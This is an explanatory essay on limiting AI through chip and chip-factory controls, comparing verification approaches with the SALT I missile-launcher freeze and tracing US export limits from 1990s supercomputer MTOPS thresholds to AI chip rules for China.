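# Limiting AI through chips and chip factories rather than models or algorithms

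## What a limit on chips would count, and why chips were proposed

A limit on chips is a proposed form of arms control for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments would agree to cap the number of AI chips anyone may make or own, or the number of chip factories and chipmaking machines that may operate, and inspectors would count them. The alternative is to limit the models that companies produce, what those models can do, or the methods for building them. Supporters of chip limits argue that chips are easier to track because they are physical objects with serial numbers and only a few firms can make good ones, whereas a model is a file and a method is an idea that can travel in a research paper or in somebody's head. Critics answer that chips get faster every year while methods need fewer of them, so a cap set in a treaty will restrict AI less over time. They also expect more countries to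 learn to make chips.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before there was any treaty on chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees those rules as the start of a non-proliferation regime. Belfield would build on them with a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that commit to handling chips safely and securely, and can show that they keep the commitment, could buy the best chips in bulk. Other proposals would cap or stop production of AI chips.

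### From chips to a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Making one takes data, algorithms and *compute*, which means both computing work and the capacity to do it. The data are largely text and images from the internet. The algorithms determine the model's structure and how it learns. Thousands of AI chips, processors such as Nvidia's H100 that do many simple calculations in parallel, provide the computing capacity. During *training*, which can last weeks or months, the chips process the data and repeatedly adjust the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that make up the finished model. *Inference* is running the model afterwards to answer a question or write a program.

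Producing one answer, which is called inference, takes a tiny fraction of the computing work that training took. But users ask for a great many answers, and by 2024 inference already occupied most of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out at length the case for governing AI through its hardware. The same chips can be used for both training and inference.

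The unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The work that goes into a training run is then a plain product:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × speed of each chip (FLOP/s) × time (seconds) × utilisation

Chips run below their rated speed in practice because they lose time waiting for data and for each other. The share of the rated speed that a chip achieves is called its utilisation. Sastry and colleagues give the H100's rated speed as 990 trillion FLOP/s and assume 30% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^18 FLOP a second, or 2.6 × 10^23 a day. The research group Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. 10,000 H100s could do that much work in about 78 days.

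A training run that takes eight days with 100,000 chips would take a little over two years with 1,000. A cap on chips therefore limits how fast anyone can train, but a developer with few chips can still reach a large total amount of computation by training for longer.

Rated speed also depends on how many digits the chip keeps for each number. The 990 trillion figure is for 16-bit numbers, and chips can run faster on shorter ones, so any limit in FLOP/s has to specify the kind of number. Inspectors can then add up a mixed stock of chips by converting each type to *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same speed. This measure leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which matter for training.

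### What inspectors would look at

The *anchor* of a limit is the thing its text names and inspectors count. Nuclear treaties have used missile launchers as anchors. For AI, possible anchors range from the machines that make chips to the ideas that go into a model.

Chipmaking machines come at the start of the supply chain. Printing the finest patterns on a chip takes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the equipment. Mauricio Baker sketches a hypothetical inspection system in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Inspectors would keep records of every cutting-edge machine and track purchases. They might also put cameras inside the few suppliers and monitor the gates permanently. A cap on machines would limit future chip production but not the chips already sold.

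*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors at fabs, the factories that turn silicon wafers into chips, establish how many chips each plant makes and of what kind. START I, an arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, set a precedent by providing for continuous monitoring of certain facilities. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds a maximum output per fab, a list of authorised designs, and the closure of fabs. Satellite images and electricity readings can confirm that a fab has closed, but counting the output of a working fab is harder because the outside of a chip reveals little about what it can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would start monitoring at fabrication, acknowledges this difficulty and leaves the definition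 of an AI chip to an annex.

A limit on the *installed stock* covers every AI chip that somebody has bought and can still use. Inspectors would walk through data centres, count processors, read serial numbers and compare them with a register of owners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes physical counts of this sort, and considers a cheating government willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the inspectors.

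A *cluster* is a set of chips with links fast enough for them to work on one task, so a limit on clusters would not apply to small or scattered holdings. The evidence for a cluster is the building, its power supply and cooling, and the cabling inside. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Clusters are easier to check when their owners declare the buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats the search for hidden data centres and for large collections of chips spread over many sites as a separate task.

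A *training-compute threshold* applies to an amount of computation rather than to a physical object such as a cluster. It is a number of FLOP above which a training run, or the resulting model, falls under a rule. Inspectors can't observe FLOP from outside, so they would need records of which chips ran, for how long, and on what code and data, plus a way to catch false records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave an early technical description of how this might work. In this scheme, each chip saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, and inspectors check it against the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.

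Inspectors can learn little from the sample unless they know about every chip. Shavit's proposal therefore needs a directory of chip owners that starts at the fab. Shavit thought this was feasible because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with fine enough features. So enforcing a limit on training runs still requires counting chips, at least when a government intends to cheat.

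Shavit also estimated how many inspectors would be needed. If the world had ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and inspectors wanted a 90% chance of catching any forbidden run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end, they would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. That would take about 232 inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world's nuclear inspectorate, had 280 in 2021. Shavit assumes that the fingerprints and transcripts work, but acknowledges that parts of both remain unsolved. Inspectors would also have to examine more chips as chips get faster, because a run of a given size would then use fewer of them.

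A limit on *capabilities* would list things that a model must not be able to do, such as designing a new pathogen, and inspectors would test for them. This kind of limit would target the danger more directly than any other. But inspectors can only test a model they have access to, and a copy can be stored on any disk. Even access may not be enough, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify directly.

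Finally, a limit on *algorithms* would forbid certain methods or research into them. Inspectors would have to examine source code, papers and people, relying on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. The historical record is discouraging. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

### The case for hardware

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, argue that computing capacity is worth controlling and that governments can control it. The first claim relies on *scaling laws*, the regular improvement of models as developers increase model size, data and computation. Between 2010 and 2023, the computation used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew some 350-million-fold. Chips improved far too slowly to account for that growth, so developers also spent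 more money to buy more of them.

The claim that governments can control computing capacity rests on four properties. AI hardware is *detectable*: the large data centres cover several football fields and need permits and heavy power connections, and only about 140 of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. It is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can cut others off from it, and because a chip busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. A file has neither feature. It is *quantifiable*, since anyone with access can count chips and measure their speed, memory and links. And it comes from *few suppliers*, with one company making most of the world's advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues grade the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same scale:

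| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The grades are the authors' judgements, not measurements. Trained models score well in one column because few firms can build the best ones, but score badly where copying makes them hard to find and count.

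The "high" rating for quantifiability applies more to the capacity of a set of chips, which is easy to measure, than to the computing work that went into a particular model. Measuring that work depends on records, and Sastry and colleagues note that standard methods for it are not yet complete. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Ansari graded 20 hardware mechanisms, some of which might supply such a check, and found that the ones most needed for a treaty are the least mature.

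A chip limit is also attractive because it would cover few chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, so inspectors could leave phones and home computers alone. They add that this may not last. A determined developer could in principle link gaming processors together, though this would be less efficient.

Proponents also acknowledge that chip limits weaken over time, because each year a dollar buys more FLOP and better algorithms need fewer FLOP for the same result. They argue that control over large clusters should still reach the leading developers, because although matching GPT-4 takes less computation every year, building the year's best model takes more. On this view, chip limits mostly affect when a capability spreads, and the rest of society has to use the delay to prepare.

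That answer works well for dangers that only the newest models pose. It is weaker if some fixed level of skill is dangerous in itself, because then the limit only delays the danger. It is weaker still for specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of a GPT-4-sized run. A limit aimed at giant clusters would not cover a biological model of similar size with harmful uses.

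### The comparison with uranium

Much of the appeal of chip limits comes from a comparison with fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Both are difficult to make, and the quantity of each matters. More fissile material means a larger explosion, and more computing work means a more capable model. As evidence for the link between computing and capability, they cite a correlation of over 95% between models' training compute and their scores on standard tests. They would require a licence for every sale, naming the chips and the buyer, and send officers to check that the chips are at their documented locations. Chips that an owner reports as no longer working would go through verified disposal so that nobody could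 secretly resell them.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, which is a narrower aim than limiting AI in general. For the great powers they rely on deterrence, with each side ready to sabotage any rival project that threatens to give its owner lasting dominance. Their argument supports tracking chips much more than it supports capping how many the United States or China may own. The correlation also doesn't show that a fixed amount of computing will keep corresponding to the same level of AI capability, because algorithms change.

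Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the same comparison and find it suggestive but inexact. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium. Chips look easier to control in one way, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while the dual-use goods on the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, have between 6 and 59 each. But chips are harder to detect at ports because they give off no radiation. Controlling them is also less effective against theft, since someone who steals a model's weights has the model and can skip the training, while someone who steals a bomb's blueprint still needs uranium.

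The main weakness, which Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describe in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, is that computations leave no physical trace. An inspector who finds ten thousand chips in a hall cannot tell from looking at them whether they have done permitted or forbidden work. With uranium, an inspector can learn what the material is for by measuring its enrichment, because a bomb needs a much higher level than a power station. Shavit had already observed that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data.

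If a treaty allows some uses of chips and bans others, counting chips is not enough, and something on or near the chip has to report what it computes. A ceiling on the number of chips avoids this problem because every chip counts, whatever it does. But the ceiling restricts medical research as much as anything dangerous, which Shavit hoped verification would let governments avoid.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that AI has no equivalent of "breakout time", the time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Nuclear inspectors can work out breakout time from a state's stockpile and centrifuges, and they use it to decide how often to visit. Inspectors couldn't do the same for AI, because nobody can predict well what a given amount of computing work will produce.

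### Two tests

One test of any item that a limit counts, whether a missile launcher or a chip, is whether other governments can check the count. They have to confirm the items that a country declares and also satisfy themselves that it has no others, which is usually harder.

A chip limit fixed when a treaty is signed tracks the danger less well as chips and algorithms improve. With a ceiling of 10,000 chips, a training run the size of GPT-4's would take 78 days at H100 speed. If chips double in speed, the same number of chips would need 39 days. If algorithms then halve the computing work needed for the same result, it would take less than 20 days without anyone breaking the limit. Counting in H100-equivalents would correct for faster chips but not for better algorithms.

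The anchors for a limit tend to be either easy to count or close to the danger, but not both. Chipmaking machines are few, and inspectors know whose facilities to watch, but years and many decisions separate a new machine from a dangerous model. A test of capabilities measures the danger directly, but only if someone hands over the right model. Chips and clusters fall between the two, since they are close enough to the danger for a limit to matter and are physical objects that inspectors can count.

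## SALT I: counting missile launchers while warheads multiplied

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, led to a limit on missile launchers, which were easy to count but soon stopped being a good measure of the nuclear danger. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two resulting agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One restricted defences against missiles. The other, the Interim Agreement, set a five-year freeze on the number of US and Soviet launchers for long-range nuclear missiles but did not limit warheads.

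### What the agreement froze

A launcher is what a missile is fired from, which was usually an underground silo for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and is a tube in the hull for a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). Article I forbade both countries to start building more ICBM silos after 1 July 1972. The text gave no totals for silos, but the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists the usual figures of 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet figure included silos still under construction and was 91 above the number in service, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*.

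For submarines, a protocol did give numbers:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes, base level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

Every tube above the base level had to replace an older launcher. To reach 710 tubes, the United States would have had to dismantle 54 old silos, so its total would have stayed at 1,710. Both countries could modernise their launchers if they kept them within set dimensions, as the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains.

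The Soviet Union got higher launcher ceilings to make up for American advantages in warheads, accuracy and multiple-warhead technology, according to a history by the Office of the Secretary of Defense Historical Office. So American negotiators knew in 1972 that launchers were only part of the balance.

SALT I's negotiators counted launchers rather than warheads because launchers were visible to satellites. The Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors to its missile bases, so the negotiators wanted something each side could check from outside. A silo takes a long time to dig and doesn't move, and missile submarines come out of a few known shipyards. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022), the two sides used satellites to check compliance. In Article V, each side promised not to interfere with the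 other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

The United States wanted to ban ICBMs on mobile launchers because they would be hard to verify. It failed to get the ban into the agreement and could only record its objection in a formal statement, according to an account republished by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* describes another dispute, over new Soviet silos that Moscow said were for launch control.

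### The warheads it left out

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, lets one missile strike several targets. After the main engines burn out, a small powered stage releases one warhead, adjusts its course and releases the next, so each falls on its own target. An earlier system, the MRV, scattered its warheads around a single target, and American analysts usually counted one missile's group of warheads as a single weapon.

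The United States already had MIRVs in service by 1972. The Minuteman III, an ICBM with up to three warheads, entered service in 1970, and the Poseidon submarine missile, with about ten, followed soon afterwards. But a satellite photograph of a closed silo can't show how many warheads are under the missile's nose cone. A declassified US options paper in the National Security Archive concluded that checking a ban on deployed MIRVs might require random inspections of the warheads, which "would almost certainly not be negotiable".

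Each government then proposed a ban that the other would not accept. The American proposal included inspectors. The Soviet one did not, and it would have stopped production and deployment but let both sides keep testing, which would have helped the Soviet Union catch up. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of US briefing notes, describes how both proposals failed over inspection.

The verification problem was real, but it was also convenient for Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history of the MIRV decision, argues that they wanted MIRVs to restore American superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would build its own. According to Cornell University Press' *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, they also wanted an agreement before the 1972 presidential campaign and cared much less about its details.

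### Launchers and warheads from 1972 to 1979

Norris, Arkin and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, estimate both countries' forces at the end of each year. Adding their figures for ICBMs and SLBMs, and leaving out bombers, gives these totals:

| | Launchers, 1972 | Launchers, 1979 | Warheads, 1972 | Warheads, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,710 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 7,232 |
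| Soviet Union | 2,050 | 2,391 | 2,005 | 6,003 |

The United States kept the same number of launchers but increased the number of warheads on them by 80%. The Soviet Union increased its launchers by 17% as new submarines entered service, and tripled its warheads.

The freeze on launchers held. It formally expired in October 1977, but both governments said they would keep to it while they negotiated a successor. In June 1979 the Soviet Union declared 1,398 silos and 950 submarine tubes (statement reproduced in Federation of American Scientists, 1979). The total of 2,348 launchers was just under 2,358, the sum of the 1972 silo total and the base level for submarines. The slightly higher figure in the table probably includes launchers on older submarines that the agreements did not count.

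Between the late 1960s and 1975, the United States doubled the number of warheads on its ICBMs without adding silos. In the late 1960s its 1,054 ICBMs carried 1,044 warheads, because ten of them had radio transmitters instead. By 1975 the air force had put Minuteman IIIs, with three warheads each, in 550 of the silos. These carried 1,650 warheads, the remaining Minuteman IIs carried 440 and the old Titans 54, for a total of 2,144.

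The launcher figures are much more certain than the Soviet warhead figures. In *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*, Norris and Cochran (1997) assume that Soviet MIRVed ICBMs carried their maximum loads, because nobody in the West knew the actual loads, but they doubt that every missile did. Pentagon estimates, which include bombers, are lower but show the same trend, with American warheads rising from 5,700 in mid-1972 to 9,200 at the start of 1979, and Soviet warheads from 2,500 to 5,000.

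The CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976) found that American launcher numbers had stayed nearly the same since the late 1960s, while MIRVs had substantially changed other measures of strength. It concluded that counting delivery vehicles (missile launchers and bombers) meant even less than before. The Soviet Union led in delivery vehicles and in the total weight its missiles could carry, while the United States led in missile warheads, which made it hard to say who was ahead.

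Launcher counts also missed accuracy, which helps decide whether a warhead can destroy a silo. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) used Soviet archives to check what American analysts had believed. The analysts knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but they thought the improved models of the late 1970s would land within about 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet planners put the figure at 350 to 400 metres. US intelligence credited the Soviet force with an ability to destroy American silos that, by Podvig's calculation, it barely reached ten years later, in 1991. Exaggerated fear of that ability helped bring about the MX and Trident II missiles.

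### Counting what a missile could carry

The SALT II treaty, which Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, still counted launchers but set separate limits on those for MIRVed missiles. It limited each side to 2,400 launchers and bombers in total, due to fall to 2,250. Within that total, it allowed 1,320 MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. No more than 1,200 of these could be MIRVed missiles, and no more than 820 of those could be ICBMs.

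To apply these limits without opening any missiles, the negotiators relied on flight tests, which each side could watch with radar and other sensors. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. The treaty also limited each existing type of ICBM to the largest number of warheads it had been tested with, and a new type to ten.

The Soviet force of the mid-1980s fits these limits closely. According to Norris and Cochran, at full deployment it had 150 SS-17s, 308 SS-18s and 360 SS-19s, a total of 818 MIRVed ICBMs, two below the ceiling. These could carry four, ten and six warheads each, respectively, or at most 5,840 in total. That was still a big increase on 1979, because SALT II let both sides keep adding warheads until they reached the limits. Some American projections in the 1970s were for 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s,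 but Norris and colleagues put the total for 1985 at 6,420. The treaty may explain only part of the difference, because the projections may have been too high.

The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but the treaty influenced what both governments did. In 1985 the United States took the submarine *Sam Rayburn* out of service to stay under the limit on MIRVed missiles.

START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991, finally limited warheads as well as launchers. Each side could have 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. For missiles, the treaty gave each type a fixed number of warheads, and the count was a multiplication:

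accountable warheads = deployed missiles of a type × warheads attributed to that type

START I attributed ten warheads to each SS-18 missile, so the 308 that the Soviet Union had in 1990 counted as 3,080 warheads. Podvig's archival figures show that 278 of them carried ten warheads and the other 30 carried a single large one, for an actual total of 2,810. The rule overstated the total by 270, which was acceptable because it kept an owner from gaining by claiming that some of its missiles were lightly loaded. START I also limited missiles of this size to 154, or 1,540 warheads by the same rule.

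Up to ten times a year, each side could pick a missile at the other's bases and check that it carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it had on board. New START, signed in 2010, replaced the attributed numbers for missiles with counts of the warheads actually on them. It expired in February 2026.

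### The case for an incomplete limit

Defenders of the Interim Agreement argued, in an assessment republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), that it should be compared with the forces each side would have had after five more years of building without it, and that it halted Soviet momentum. According to the American briefing notes, Soviet yards were producing eight or nine submarines a year, and the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern boats with more than 1,000 missiles by 1977. The agreement limited it to 62 boats and 950 missiles. The United States gave up little in return, since it could not have had its own next submarine ready before 1978.

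Critics thought this too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* presents the complaint that the agreement had legitimised the Soviet build-up.

The better defence of SALT I is that it made the later treaties easier to reach. Each side agreed to let the other monitor it by satellite, and the two set up a standing commission to handle disputes. SALT II kept counting launchers and added the rules on MIRVs, and START I added inspectors. A treaty that let Americans look inside Soviet missiles was probably impossible in 1972, so waiting for one would have meant no limit.

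Nineteen years passed between the SALT I freeze on missile launchers and the signing of a treaty that limited warheads. By 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had about 17,500 warheads on their missiles, nearly three times as many as in 1972.

### Chips as launchers

In a treaty on chips, the chip would correspond to the launcher, and the capability a developer can get from a given amount of compute would correspond to the warhead load. Counting in H100-equivalents would account for faster chips much as START I accounted for bigger missiles, by assigning a fixed value to each type. Better algorithms are more like MIRVs because they increase what each counted chip can do without any change an inspector could see. As with MIRVs in 1972, the negotiators would know about the problem when they signed, since researchers already measure how quickly algorithms improve.

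Missiles differ from chips in how far their load can grow. A missile can lift only so much, so adding warheads requires smaller warheads or a bigger missile. When Soviet engineers improved the SS-18 in the late 1970s, they raised its load from eight warheads to ten, and SALT II could then fix the maximum at ten. Nobody knows the corresponding maximum for how much algorithms can get out of a chip. START I could overcount the SS-18's warheads because ten was a safe upper limit, but a treaty on chips would have no such limit to use.

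MIRVs also spread slowly, and the other side could watch it happen. The Soviet Union had to test its new missiles in flight and then install them silo by silo. Even in 1979, the fastest year in the estimates by Norris and colleagues, it added fewer than 1,000 ICBM warheads. By contrast, an AI developer can test a better training method inside a data centre and then use it on every chip it owns, without adding hardware that a satellite or an inspector could find. A chip treaty initially as incomplete as SALT I would therefore need its first revision much sooner than SALT I got one.

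## Export limits set by computing speed, from 1990s supercomputers to AI chips for China

The United States has twice used computing speed to decide which hardware its rivals may buy. In the 1990s it required licences to export computers above a certain speed, mainly to keep them out of weapons programmes in countries such as China and Russia. It raised that limit nearly a thousandfold in eleven years. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of fast AI chips to China, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just under the limit. Both sets of rules limited sales, not what a country may own, but a treaty on chips would have to measure computing in much the same way.

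### Supercomputers and MTOPS

Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed government approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. This became unenforceable because factories around the world were making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department let exporters sell the simplest models freely. It kept its controls on supercomputers, so it had to define what counted as a supercomputer.

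*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, describes several attempts to set a threshold based on computing speed. A 1988 proposal set it at 160 million floating-point operations per second, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1 supercomputer. In 1990 Western governments adopted a new measure, Composite Theoretical Performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It is calculated from a machine's specifications rather than measured by timing a real program. The formula combines the processors' speeds for different kinds of arithmetic and adjusts for the length of the numbers and, to a small extent, for how fast data moves inside the machine.

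In 1991 the United States and Japan, then the main makers of supercomputers, agreed on a limit of 195 MTOPS. Above it, most sales came with safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance or software that recorded what the computer did. The limit then rose quickly:

| Year of agreement or announcement | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
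| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, gives the figures from 1996 onwards. These figures are for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Military buyers there faced lower limits until 2000. Over the whole period the limit doubled about every 13 months.

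The limit rose as faster computers came on the market. Intel's Itanium processor reportedly prompted the last increase. One Itanium scored 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 processors scored 190,000, which became the new limit. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000, so an ordinary office machine could exceed the limit the government had set for Chinese civilian buyers in 1996.

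Even allies struggled to agree on the limit. In 1993 the United States wanted to raise it from 195 to 2,000, but Japan would accept only 1,500. Congress slowed the process further in 1997 by passing a law that required the president to justify some increases in writing and wait six months before they took effect.

The same law required officials to inspect every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a country in the group that included China and Russia. China allowed no inspections until 1998. By January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers no longer fast enough to need controls. Meanwhile, Chinese authorities were refusing access to some of the advanced machines.

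### Which computers a government can control

Goodman and colleagues argued that a useful limit has to lie between two speeds. The lower is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot realistically keep track of, because a limit below it burdens sellers without denying much to a determined buyer. The upper is the minimum speed needed for the military work that the government wants to prevent. If computers that governments cannot keep track of become fast enough for all of that work, no useful limit is left.

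Analysts judged whether a government could control a computer by its size and age, how easily the owner could upgrade it, how many the maker had sold, whether it sold through dealers, and what the cheapest version cost. By most of these measures, the Silicon Graphics Challenge was hard to control, and several thousand were in use. Machines of this class could cost over a million dollars with every processor installed, but a customer could buy a small one, below the export limit, for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and add processor boards later without telling the manufacturer. Companies' estimates of how many machines they could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

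Goodman and colleagues put the lower speed at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They also found a group of military research tasks that needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield and other operational tasks that needed at least about 10,000. So a useful limit was still possible in 1995, but would not be for long. They wanted the government to recalculate both speeds at least once a year.

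The upper speed also moves. Goodman and colleagues noted that the computing power needed for a given military task tends to fall as algorithms and software improve, so the gap can close from both sides. New tasks that need faster machines can reopen it, but a country that only wants to do the previous decade's military tasks can eventually do them on an ordinary computer. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray, far slower than a 2004 desktop.

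The US government relied on this study when it relaxed its controls in 1996. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, thought the government had relied on the study too much. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them. A companion GAO report added that the government had not worked out what speeds particular countries would need for military work, except for nuclear weapons.

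GAO had a point about controllability, since a computer can be sold by hundreds of dealers and still be hard for a Chinese weapons laboratory to buy and keep. In 1997 a Sun computer reportedly reached a military research institute in Changsha through a Hong Kong distributor, but the United States found out and recovered it the same year. Goodman and colleagues were nevertheless right about the direction and pace of change. A later review by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, found that widely available computers had surpassed the 1995 control levels.

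### A new measure in 2006

By the early 2000s MTOPS had also become a bad way to compare computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the MTOPS formula did not properly distinguish a collection of cheap processors from a specially built vector machine. Vector machines apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were much more valuable for national security work. The formula also gave credit for arithmetic on short numbers, an ability added to cheap processors for multimedia. This inflated their scores by up to a factor of two without making them any better at scientific calculation.

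The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits and gives vector processors three times the weight of others:

adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

The result is in "weighted teraflops" when speeds are given in trillions of FLOP/s. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a computer made of ordinary processors would reach at 2.5 trillion FLOP/s and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. The bureau chose this level partly because China already had clusters of ordinary processors on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Other proposals would have counted processors or included memory and connection speeds in the formula, but these raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

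The bureau still used this measure for general-purpose computers in 2023, but it does not suit AI because AI chips do most of their calculations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which the 2006 formula was designed to exclude.

### A speed limit for AI chips

In October 2022 the bureau wrote a separate limit for AI chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it wanted to hold back weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions. Its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a new measure, later called total processing performance:

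total processing performance = speed (trillion operations per second) × length of the numbers (bits)

An H100 does 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. The limit was just below the score of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip that met both conditions.

Because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could comply by slowing down the links and leaving the arithmetic alone. It did this to the A100 and the H100, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800:

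| Chip | Score | Link speed (GB/s) | Status for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, then subject to licensing |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Licensed case by case from January 2026 |

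For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips with the full arithmetic speed of an H100. The slower links hampered large training runs, where chips constantly exchange results, but engineers could work around some of this problem. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law and Economics, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek set aside part of each H800 to manage the traffic between chips.

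In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition on links, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added a rule on *performance density*, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Even a chip that scored 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Without this rule, a manufacturer could have packaged together several small chips that each scored below 4,800. A designer could still lower the density by making the chip bigger, but would have to pay for the extra silicon.

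A second band of restrictions began at a score of 2,400 for chips of moderate density. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370. The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it kept the fast links and read data from memory faster than the H100. Memory speed often limits the speed of inference, so the H20 was much better suited to inference than to training. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20 as well, and in July it said it would grant them.

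### Why the number goes out of date

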